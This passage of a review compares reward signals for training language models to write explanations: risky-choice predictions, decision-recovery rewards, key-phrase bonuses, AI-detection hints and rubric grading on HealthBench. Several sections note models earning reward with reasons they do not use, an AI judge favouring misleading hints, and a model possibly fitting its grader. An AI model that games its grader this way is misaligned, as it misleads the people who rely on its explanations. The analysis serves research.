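The swap experiment is better evidence that the reasoning affects the prediction. When the untrained model continued from the trained model's reasoning, its error fell from .0694 to .0212. When the trained model continued from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from .0148 to .0695. The researchers also prompted the two supervised models to reason aloud, but their reasoning did not reduce the untrained model's error (.0785 and .0728). So the trained model's text contains information that largely determines the prediction. In some cases, though, the second model may simply have copied an answer that the text stated in words. The researchers deleted only the formatted prediction at the end, and one of the five kinds of reasoning they identified consists of reaching the final prediction.

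Twenty volunteers, who did not see the predictions, preferred the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model's in 61.5% of comparisons. Only half of them worked in psychology or cognitive science, and on average they rated their own knowledge of risky choice at 3.5 out of 5, so their preference is hardly an expert judgement. The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to act as an expert in judgement and decision-making and score the outputs from 0 to 100. Its scores rose a little, levelled off after the first of the three passes through the data and dipped slightly at the end, whereas test error reached its lowest point at 2.6 passes. For most of the run, better predictions did not bring higher ratings, even though GPT-4.1 was scoring the prediction along with the reasoning.

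Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human choices with artificial ones whose cause they knew. In one version, everybody chose the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning soon concentrated on calculating and comparing expected values, although it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which played no part in the data. In another version, the choice shares were random numbers, which no reasoning could help predict. The model's text degenerated into gibberish in several languages, and its predictions settled at 50%. Evidently the reward kept the reasoning sensible only while sensible reasoning improved the predictions.

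In a third version, the shares depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had, so an option with one outcome always got two-thirds of the choices against an option with two. The model learned to predict this almost perfectly, with a reward approaching 0.97. Complexity aversion, the only cause of these choices, rose from about 16th to about 6th among the concepts mentioned most often in the model's reasoning. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the explanations adapt to the data, and they attribute the irrelevant concepts that remained to the prompt, which still described the task as predicting human choices. Both points are fair, but a model with nearly perfect predictions still mentioned several wrong causes more often than the right one.

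How well the method works also depends on what the model can do before training. With Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a smaller model from Google, reinforcement learning produced a higher error (.0526) than the two supervised methods (.0162 and .0163). The small model's reasoning did not include calculating expected values. Zhu and colleagues infer that this kind of training mostly brings out ideas already in the model. They doubt that it would have led a model to discover prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, if the model's original training data had predated the theory.

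### Different explanations, same score

Suppose that 71% of people chose a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92 over a certain $27. Three outputs contain the same correct prediction, 71%, but different explanations. In the first, most people notice that the gamble has a higher expected value, which is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70. In the second, people exaggerate the 10% chance of winning $92. In the third, people tend to pick whichever option comes second. All three outputs earn the same reward, so training reinforces them equally.

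The best argument for the method is that the reward covers thousands of varied problems, so it favours rules that predict well. A model that really predicted from the order of the options, for example, would do badly whenever the less popular option came second. However, the reward can't distinguish between rules that make the same predictions throughout the dataset, and it doesn't depend on reasons that the model writes down but doesn't use. The clutter in the complexity experiment probably consisted of such reasons.

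Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, uses the study by Zhu and colleagues as a test case. He distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account tracks what produced the choice. Reasoning that helps prediction is better evidence than reasoning that only sounds plausible, but a model that is good at both predicting choices and writing rationales could produce it without explaining them. Showing that the text faithfully reports how the model reached its prediction would not be enough either, because the text is supposed to explain people's choices, and the model may predict those correctly through a different process from the one people used.

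Wang's remedy is to state which cause an explanation claims and then test a situation in which that cause would make a difference. For example, one could subtract $30 from every payoff in the problem above. Option A becomes a certain loss of $3, and option B becomes a 90% chance of losing $5 and a 10% chance of winning $62. The difference in expected value is still $4.70, so someone who only compares expected values should choose as before. Loss aversion could affect choices in this version but not in the original, which had no losses. If the observed shares changed, that would be evidence against the expected-value explanation. A developer could build pairs like this into the training data, and the same simple reward would then distinguish between more explanations. This would require new experiments with people, but no expert ratings.

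### Rewarding text from which a reader can recover the decision

The swap experiment tested whether a second model could use the reasoning to reach the right prediction. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, used a similar check as a reward. Their explanation model is given a question and its possible answers, or the state of a game and its possible moves, but not the decision it has to explain. The reward depends on the probability that a reader model assigns to the true decision when given the resulting explanation.

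Each sentence also gets its own reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the true decision starts at 25%, rises to 30% after the first sentence, stays there after the second and reaches 80% after the third. The rewards are then 0.05, 0 and 0.50. The second sentence gets no reward because it added no new information about the decision. This helps to penalise padding, which a single reward at the end cannot pick out.

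Three open models served as readers. Yang and colleagues did not use their probabilities directly, but trained a further model, called a rectified flow, to produce similar ones from random noise and the text. GPT-4o then tried to recover the true decision from the finished explanations:

| Task | Readers' probabilities used directly | Best other trained method | Rectified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
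| Mathematics word problems | 69.4% | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Professional examination questions | 70.3% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Combat in the game StarCraft II | 64.0% | 72.2% | 76.4% |

The paper offers a proof that the flow can remove the AI readers' errors and recover human judgements if those errors are random noise of about the size the developer assumes. The result seems wrong as stated, because when the assumed noise is exactly right, a well-trained flow reproduces the AI readers' scores, including their errors. The assumption also leaves out consistent bias, which does the most harm in training. But the improvement in the table doesn't depend on the proof.

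Forty-five people also tried to recover the answers to mathematics problems. They were right 89.2% of the time with the new explanations, compared with 63.5% and 59.1% with those from two other methods. This 26-point lead over the next-best method is much larger than the 4-point lead in GPT-4o's results. However, each person reviewed only three samples, so the human figure is probably an overestimate.

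An obvious way to earn this reward is to state the decision outright. When the researchers masked explicit statements of it, GPT-4o's success fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 points, so the rest of the text usually indicated the decision too. But text can indicate a decision without giving the reason for it. Two of the three explanations of the 71% figure, the one about expected value and the one about the exaggerated chance of $92, would lead a reader to predict that most people take the gamble. If they did so equally strongly, they would again earn the same reward. In the paper's examination examples, the decision to be recovered is the correct answer, so the model learns to argue convincingly for correct answers, which is useful but closer to teaching than to explaining why somebody decided as they did.

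### Adding a reward for key phrases

A more direct approach is to score part of the content. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, did this for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two names in a sentence are related. Their model reads two sentences, answers whether both express the same relation, and explains its answer. In one example that misled a model, one sentence gives another name for a person and the other gives a former name of a company. The model answered yes because both contain the words "known as", but the dataset does not count them as the same relation.

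The accuracy reward was 3 for a correct yes, 1 for a correct no, −1 for a wrong no and −3 for a wrong yes. A second version added a bonus, for correct answers only, based on a list of about ten phrases per relation. For a person's schooling, for example, good explanations contained words such as "enroll" and "attend". A language model extracted the phrases from explanations that the untrained model had given for correct answers, and the researchers added words from the relation's label, so no expert wrote the lists.

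The bonus divides the number of listed phrases by the length of the explanation. A 40-word explanation with three phrases about the relation (weight 1) and one about the type of name (weight 0.4) scores

(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / (40 / 5) = 0.425

A correct yes gets a total of 3.425, while an equally correct explanation with none of the phrases gets 3. The bonus therefore separates explanations that an accuracy reward alone would score the same.

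Guo and colleagues tested two models on two datasets. The table gives F1, an accuracy measure that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. It also gives the total human rating for 40 explanations per model, out of a maximum of 120.

| Model and dataset | F1: untrained | F1: accuracy reward | F1: with phrases | Rating: untrained | Rating: accuracy reward | Rating: with phrases |
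|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 31.1 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 89 | 93 | 111 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TACRED | 28.8 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 85 | 87 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NYT29 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 48.1 | 59 | 58 | 91 |

The accuracy reward alone could improve explanations. Phi-4's ratings on NYT29 rose by 18 points as its F1 more than doubled. Where accuracy improved only a little, the ratings hardly moved. The phrase bonus raised ratings in every case. The clearest example is the third row, where F1 barely changed but the rating rose by 17 points. The raters scored equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model, so a higher rating doesn't just reflect more correct answers.

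The last row makes the phrase bonus look more effective than it is, because training with the accuracy reward alone had stalled there and barely changed the model. The rating scale also overlaps with the reward, because one of the scale's three points was for an explanation that matched the dataset's way of labelling relations, and the phrase lists came partly from those labels. Two annotators with a background in language technology developed the ratings. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but the researchers measured it in only one of the four settings.

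The same method would be hard to use for gambles. In relation extraction, the correct label names the relation, so it also indicates which words belong in a good explanation. But a result such as 71% of people choosing option B doesn't show why they chose it. A developer could still reward words such as "loss aversion", but the model would learn to use psychological terms whether or not they applied. Somebody would need to know the explanation for each problem before deciding which phrases to reward.

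### When accurate reasoning is hard to read

So far, training for accuracy has left explanations about as good as before or somewhat better. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a case where the two goals conflict. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to teach four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of worked reasoning, all paired with correct answers:

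- the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model known for long deliberation;
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards;
- short, correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

Of these four kinds of reasoning, R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, and the program's correct reasoning produced the least accurate models. The researchers then showed each kind to a separate group of 25 people, who rated five examples on five-point scales. Their ratings almost reversed the order. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 for how well people could follow each step without confusion, while the program's scored 4.84. On mental demand, where lower is better, R1's scored 4.65 and the program's scored 2.31.

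Length probably accounts for much of this. R1's reasoning is very wordy, which may give a model more to learn from while tiring a human reader, but the experiment did not separate length from content. People also rated the reasoning used for training, not what the trained models wrote. The conflict isn't inevitable. Guo and colleagues' phrase bonus made explanations shorter, better rated and at least as accurate, and the volunteers in the gamble study preferred the reasoning that predicted better.

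Bhambri and colleagues recommend letting models reason in whatever way works and producing a separate explanation for the user. This removes the conflict, but it gives up the main attraction of the gamble study, where the text that people read also shapes the prediction. A separate explanation needs its own reward, and rewarding ease of reading would not be enough, since people can follow a text easily and still decide badly. Developers can't count on the accuracy reward to make explanations useful either. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correctly judging whether a text was AI-written. People who read its explanations reached an estimated accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 63.7% with explanations trained on human decisions.

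## Four reward signals compared by whether explanations help people decide

Those last two figures come from an experiment by Shu and colleagues, who trained one model, the newer Qwen 3.6 27B, with four different rewards and measured how well people decided with the explanations it then wrote. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Each post has a known author, so each decision can be marked right or wrong. People are bad at this task and the model is good at it, so a helpful explanation could improve their decisions a lot.

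The AI-written posts were meant to be hard to spot. A language model summarised a real post in one to three sentences, and a second prompt called for a rewrite in the style of an "authentic Reddit user", without bullet points, emojis or lists of three words. The balanced dataset contained 4,520 posts, each 50 to 250 words long.

The explanations are hints of two to six bullet points. Every point begins with "Look for", and no hint may state a verdict, because the researchers wanted readers to go back to the post and make up their own minds. A hint can still favour one verdict. For example, one AI-written post contained the words "pumped but pretty nervous". An accurate hint could tell readers to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts, which suggest a machine, or for informal words such as "pumped", which suggest a person.

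In the first round, GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote the hints without any special training. The readers were 2,452 volunteers on Northwestern University's public website *AI or Human?*, who made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The hints seem to have pushed them towards answering "human". With GPT's hints, they correctly identified 66% of the posts by people but only 37% of the posts by AI.

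### How the four rewards worked

**Human decisions.** The researchers used the 21,263 decisions to train a decision simulator, a model that reads a post and a hint and predicts how likely a reader is to answer "AI". During reinforcement learning, the simulator scored each new hint by q, the predicted probability that a reader would answer correctly:

reward = 1 + log(q)

The logarithm is the natural one, and a lower bound stops the penalty from growing without limit as q approaches zero.

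| Predicted chance of a correct answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −1.30, before the lower bound |

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the reward, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59. The reward therefore puts most weight on eliminating misleading hints. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared this formula with rewarding q directly. The added 1 cancels out in GRPO, except where the lower bound applies. Training also subtracted 0.001 per token to keep hints short. If one hint gives a 50% chance of a correct answer, a hint 100 tokens longer must raise that chance to about 55% to earn the same reward.

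GRPO compares hints for the same post, so the simulator has to respond to the hints and not only to the post's difficulty. It did, predicting 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the post.

**Simulated decisions.** This arm of the experiment was identical, except that Qwen 3.6 made all 21,263 decisions and the simulator learnt from those.

**AI preferences.** Qwen 3.6, the model the policy started from, chose the better of two hints for the same post. The prompt called it an expert evaluator and listed five criteria: clarity, relevance, usefulness, distinctiveness and coverage. The prompt did not reveal who had written the post. The policy then learnt from these choices through Direct Preference Optimization.

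**Verifiable reward.** In the last arm, the policy wrote a hint and then its own verdict, "AI" or "Human". The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the hint's content.

### What happened when people used the hints

The final experiment used 678 posts not used in training. The researchers randomly assigned each of 693 participants to one of the four kinds of hint and collected 7,455 decisions. They estimated accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for differences in post difficulty and participant skill.

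| Reward used in training | Participants | Accuracy, all posts | Accuracy, posts by people | Accuracy, posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Verifiable reward | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| AI preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy is 60.4% to 66.8% with human decisions, 50.9% to 59.2% with simulated decisions and 47.5% to 54.5% with AI preferences. Readers were more accurate with human decisions than with any of the other three reward signals, including the verifiable reward, and each difference is statistically significant. The order of the other three is much less certain, and there is no good evidence that readers did better than chance with AI preferences.

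The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because the two arms used the same algorithm and the same number of decisions, and differed only in who made the decisions. Their results differed by 8.6 points. The 12.7-point gap in the comparison with AI preferences is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the algorithm. Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs chosen in advance, whereas GRPO keeps scoring the policy's latest outputs.

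The verifiable reward did teach the model to detect AI text. Its verdicts on test posts were right 85.7% of the time, about 31 percentage points more often than those of people who read its hints. For an AI-written post about a student struggling to build a computer processor, its hint was to look for "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes", while the model trained on human decisions pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers". The first hint would probably make most readers think of a human author, and nothing in the verifiable reward discouraged such hints.

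Two features of the experiment make me-too confidence in the exact figures unwise.

The groups differ greatly in size. Equal random assignment would put about 173 people in each and would almost never produce a split as uneven as 230 against 119. Either the researchers did not give each group an equal chance of being assigned, or more people left some groups than others before making a recorded decision. If people left, those who stayed may differ in skill or patience from one group to the next.

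The experiment also had no arm with hints from the untrained Qwen model and no arm without hints. The closest thing to a baseline is the 51.3% from the first round, but it comes from other models' hints on different posts. Training on AI preferences may therefore have had no effect, or even made the hints worse.

Still, 63.7% accuracy is respectable for this kind of task. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues gave 95 people two types of AI-generated explanation to help them identify a text's author, and neither type improved their overall accuracy.

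### Why the AI judge preferred misleading hints

To see what the AI judge had rewarded, Shu and colleagues searched the hints for words that imply a human author, such as "typo" and "awkward", or an AI author, such as "polished" and "balanced". Of the hints that the judge preferred, 91.1% pointed to a human author when a person had written the post, and 83.6% still did when an AI had written it.

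Such hints are correlated with wrong answers. In the first round, volunteers recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hint pointed to AI, but only 37.3% when it pointed to a person. Although the posts that received hints pointing to AI may have been easier to recognise anyway, the 28-point gap is large.

The criteria in the judge's prompt probably explain part of the failure. They favoured hints about features present in the post, and the AI-written posts contained informal language because the rewriting prompt specified a casual style. A hint that points out this language is clear, specific and accurate, but it leads the reader to the wrong answer. The other three rewards depended on the post's true author, which the judge was not given, so they could penalise this kind of mistake at least indirectly.

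The judge's preferences can't explain the whole 83.6%, because the judge could only choose between the two hints it was given. Among the first-round hints for AI-written posts, 52.8% used vocabulary that implies AI. If the judge's pairs had come from a similar pool, both hints would have used such vocabulary in about 28% of pairs (0.528 × 0.528), so even a judge that avoided it whenever possible could have done so in only 72%. The hints in the actual pairs must have implied human authorship more often than the first-round hints did, unless the two counts classified hints differently. A better judge would have helped only where at least one of the two hints was good.

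A stronger judge, combined with the true labels, might do better. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) trained an explainable detector for the same task. The reward depended partly on how credible another company's model, Grok-4.1-Fast, rated each of the detector's comments, and partly on whether the comment pointed to the true author. Five AI judges preferred the detector's comments to those of human experts in 72.3% of comparisons, though the detector's comments were about 24% longer, which may have helped. The researchers could not afford a test with human readers, and given the result for AI preferences above, this win rate is weak evidence that readers would decide better.

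### Why a good detector is a poor stand-in for a reader

The arm with simulated decisions fell short even though it had the true labels, probably because Qwen was too good at the task. Its decisions on posts with hints were right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to detect AI text. If so, its answers depended much less on the hint than a person's would.

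Suppose there are two candidate hints for the same AI-written post, one helpful and one misleading. People might be right 65% of the time with the helpful hint and 37% with the misleading one, roughly the rates in the first round. Qwen might be right 90% of the time with the helpful hint and 85% with the misleading one (these two figures are invented).

| Whose decisions trained the simulator | Reward for helpful hint | Reward for misleading hint | Difference |
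|---|---|---|---|
| People's | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Qwen's | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The difference is about ten times smaller in the second row. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the misleading hint would get the higher reward if it were about 60 tokens shorter. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores would enlarge the difference again, but it would also enlarge the simulator's errors.

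Qwen's decisions also varied much less than people's. For a given post and hint, it gave its most common answer 95.3% of the time. This made its decisions easy to learn, and the simulator trained on them had a log loss of 0.13, compared with 0.50 for the simulator trained on people (lower is better). However, the aim was to predict people's decisions, and the simulator with the lower loss predicted Qwen's.

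The paper describes this arm as prompting the model to act as a human decision-maker, but the prompt in its appendix only asks whether an AI or a human wrote the text. It doesn't mention playing a person or making a person's mistakes. The result therefore shows that the model's own judgement is a poor substitute for a reader's. A prompt that described an ordinary reader might have worked better, although other research gives some reason for doubt. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had language models stand in for the participants in nine published experiments on operations management. The models often reproduced the main effects, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that four models matched or beat people on each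 of its psychological tasks, and that the models' patterns of error were generally unlike people's.

An explanation is most useful to people who cannot do the task well themselves, but a model strong enough to advise them may be too strong to simulate them well as readers.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

None of the four arms used human preferences. Shu and colleagues substituted AI labels for human ones, citing the parity Lee and colleagues had found between the two on summaries and dialogue. So the experiment shows that hints preferred by an AI judge can be useless to readers, but not whether this is also true of hints preferred by people.

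Other studies suggest that the same may well be true of people's preferences. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same model's reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. One format was plain step-by-step reasoning, and another presented a plan before carrying it out.

| | Plan first | Plain steps |
|---|---|---|
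| Chosen as favourite | 26% | 22% |
| Planted errors correctly located | 57.1% | 95.5% |
| Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | 19.2% | 7.7% |

People liked the two formats about equally, but one was far better for finding errors. The worse format led by only two votes, which is too few to show that people preferred it. A reward based on which format people chose as their favourite would have missed the difference in how well they found errors.

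Satisfaction ratings can be just as uninformative. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations people could act on with placebo explanations that gave them nothing to use. People performed much better with the first kind but were equally satisfied with both. Their satisfaction was more closely related to how well they did than to which explanation they received.

An explanation can also make people agree with an AI more often without helping them tell when it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), groups of 25 people with a high-school education judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The published rates imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they saw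 arguments on both sides. With groups this small, these differences could be due to chance. The rise from 53% to 58% is consistent with the rise in accepted wrong answers that Wen and colleagues reported, although their flawed training setup weakens the comparison.

In the largest of these studies, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results with the help of an AI prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the style made no significant difference to accuracy.

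A reward based on human decisions avoids this problem because persuasion counts as a success only when it leads to the correct answer. But the hints it produced may still persuade partly by signalling the model's verdict through words such as "smooth" and "balanced", and the reward doesn't depend on whether the features they mention are the ones the model relied on.

In that case, it might be simpler to show people the verdict. Marusich and colleagues found that a prediction alone helped people about as much as a prediction with an explanation. Shu and colleagues didn't test a prediction alone. A reader who always followed the verdicts of the model trained with the verifiable reward would be right about 86% of the time, far above 63.7%. Hints make more sense when the reader has to justify the decision or has information that the model lacks. For example, a teacher who suspects a student of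 using AI knows the student's earlier work and may have to defend an accusation at a hearing.

### What the method would cost in a specialist field

The simulator can save far more human decisions than the 21,263 used to build it. Reinforcement learning used a quarter of the posts, about 1,130. With eight hints per post and three passes through the data, training produced roughly 27,000 hints. Estimating each hint's success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 readers, or 2.7 million decisions for the whole run. One reader per hint would take only about 27,000 decisions, but a single answer is weak evidence of how well a hint works. The simulator can also score hints in later runs without new decisions, as long as those hints are similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

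The readers in this experiment were volunteers from the public who needed no expertise. To train explanations of blood tests for family doctors, a developer would need family doctors to read the explanations and decide whether to refer patients. At an assumed two minutes per decision, 21,263 decisions would take about 710 hours. That is less than a twentieth of the 15,700 hours estimated earlier for having experts score every output in a small run, but it is still a lot of doctors' time.

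The developer would also need to know the right decision in each case, since q is the probability of a correct answer. For referrals, later tests might show this. For a dietitian's advice or a psychologist's account of a client's behaviour, there may be no such record, and the developer would again have to ask experts what a good answer looks like.

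## Expert-written criteria applied by an AI grader in medicine and science

Specialists can write criteria for a good answer before the policy generates any answers. For example, a dietitian might specify that advice about breakfast cereals should recommend ones with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. An AI judge can check every output against that criterion, which takes far less knowledge than deciding how much sugar is too much. The dietitian only has to write the rubric, so a longer training run doesn't take more of their time.

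A rubric saves more expert time when more prompts share it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which dietitians and maths teachers wrote criteria for chatbot answers. They took about ten minutes per prompt, plus another 15 to revise the criteria after reading three outputs. If an expert took two minutes to score each output, scoring 16 outputs for a prompt would take 32 minutes. Writing a new rubric for each prompt would save about two-thirds of that time on the first pass through the data, or about a fifth if the expert also revised the rubric. The saving grows with each further pass or run because the rubric stays valid when the outputs change. A rubric that covers a whole task, such as explaining sepsis warnings, takes almost no expert time per output.

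### Turning a list of criteria into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. A language model, not an expert, wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer, which supplied the facts a good response should contain. The reference answers came from existing datasets. The paper describes such answers as written by experts or stronger language models, so some of the "expert" knowledge may also have come from a model.

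Each criterion has one of four labels, and the researchers gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. In explicit aggregation, an AI judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

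One prompt describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to three invented answers.

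| Criterion | Weight | A: 150 mEq, fully explained | B: all 780 mEq at once | C: "150 mEq" and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Says that the test result indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 3.0 / 3.0 = 1.00 | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 |

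Answer B recommends five times the reference dose and still gets a higher reward than answer C. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their mean reward would be 0.59, and training would suppress C (−0.26) more strongly than B (−0.16). The other three criteria would probably widen the gap, since two of them reward showing the calculation and using the patient's figures. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but the formula only withholds that criterion's weight. A developer who wants a dangerous dose to disqualify an answer has to add a rule for it, such as setting the reward to zero.

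In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat the overdose as decisive, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

Checking criteria separately should also reduce random error. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if a judge makes independent errors of equal size on every criterion, the variance of the combined score is smaller than that of a single criterion by the factor

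(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the four weights above, this is 9 / 2.58, or about 3.5, so the typical error falls by almost half. Errors that the criteria share, such as those from a judge that wrongly treats 780 mEq as a safe first dose, do not average out.

### What the list and the expert's answer each add

In the ICLR version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) report that their best rubric method beat training on direct 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test using medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Writing a rubric for each prompt worked better than using the same four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) for all of them.

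A smaller experiment separates the effect of the list from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which clinicians had vetted ideal answers, and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the overall HealthBench score.

| What the judge produced | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

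The judge read the reference answer in the top row, and the model that wrote the rubric read it in the bottom row. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. The weakest rubric method scored 32.0% and ratings with a reference answer scored 31.7%, which is no real difference, although the paper describes the rubric method as significantly better. A developer who already has expert answers gets roughly four more points from turning them into rubrics.

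Physicians had also written criteria for these prompts, and training on those gave 34.8%, slightly less than the 35.9% from model-written criteria. Another run in the paper, apparently with the same setup as the 35.9% run, scored 37.2%, so the one-point gap could easily be noise. Still, the result gives no reason to have physicians write criteria if they have already written or approved good answers.

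A model trained only to imitate the expert answers scored 20.4%, lower than with any of the reinforcement learning methods. This differs from what Sharma and colleagues found with GPT-4's answers, perhaps because the physicians did not try to cover everything HealthBench awards points for.

HealthBench may overstate the benefit of the rubric methods. It scores answers against a list of criteria, as the reward did, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs in both training and testing. Some of the 31% gain may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

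The result was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because language models have difficulty anticipating the mistakes that matter. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. The researchers say that they phrased pitfalls positively, so that an answer meets the criterion by avoiding the mistake, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself, an answer that "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. A judge that applied this literally would give credit for the omission.

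### How far physicians agree about whether an answer meets a criterion

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest example of physicians writing criteria for an AI judge. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians from 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's article *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out the credit for useful ones.

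To check its grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI asked physicians to decide whether responses met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed less often than that, but applying a written criterion clearly still required medical judgement.

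GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Both rates were between 55% and 75% on HealthBench's own measure. GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.709, while the physicians' F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic. So on average, GPT-4.1 can replace a physician as the grader with little loss of fidelity. But the check covered only 34 criteria, each of which applied to many conversations. The tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation could be easier or harder to judge. Average agreement could also hide a consistent bias.

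Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of physician accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so differences in strictness were not the main problem. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by including the patient's age, medicines and history in the prompt, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

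Physicians also agreed far more about clearly good or bad responses than about middling ones. This is a problem for GRPO because the outputs in a group will often be close in quality, so the judge has to make the distinctions that physicians disagree about.

### Who should write the criteria

Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used the services of such professionals, and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three prompts in a field, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three outputs.

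For advice to a woman with Crohn's disease, one dietitian required a daily fluid goal in ounces equal to half her weight in pounds. A language model's criterion was "clear, actionable dietary advice" suited to a 25-year-old woman with the disease. An AI judge can check the dietitian's criterion with arithmetic, but it can apply the model's only if it can already recognize good advice for Crohn's disease, so criteria like the model's add little to an overall rating. Lay users asked for plain language, clear layout and affordable food. They know better than a dietitian whether they can follow the advice, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest collecting their criteria during ordinary usability tests, at little extra cost.

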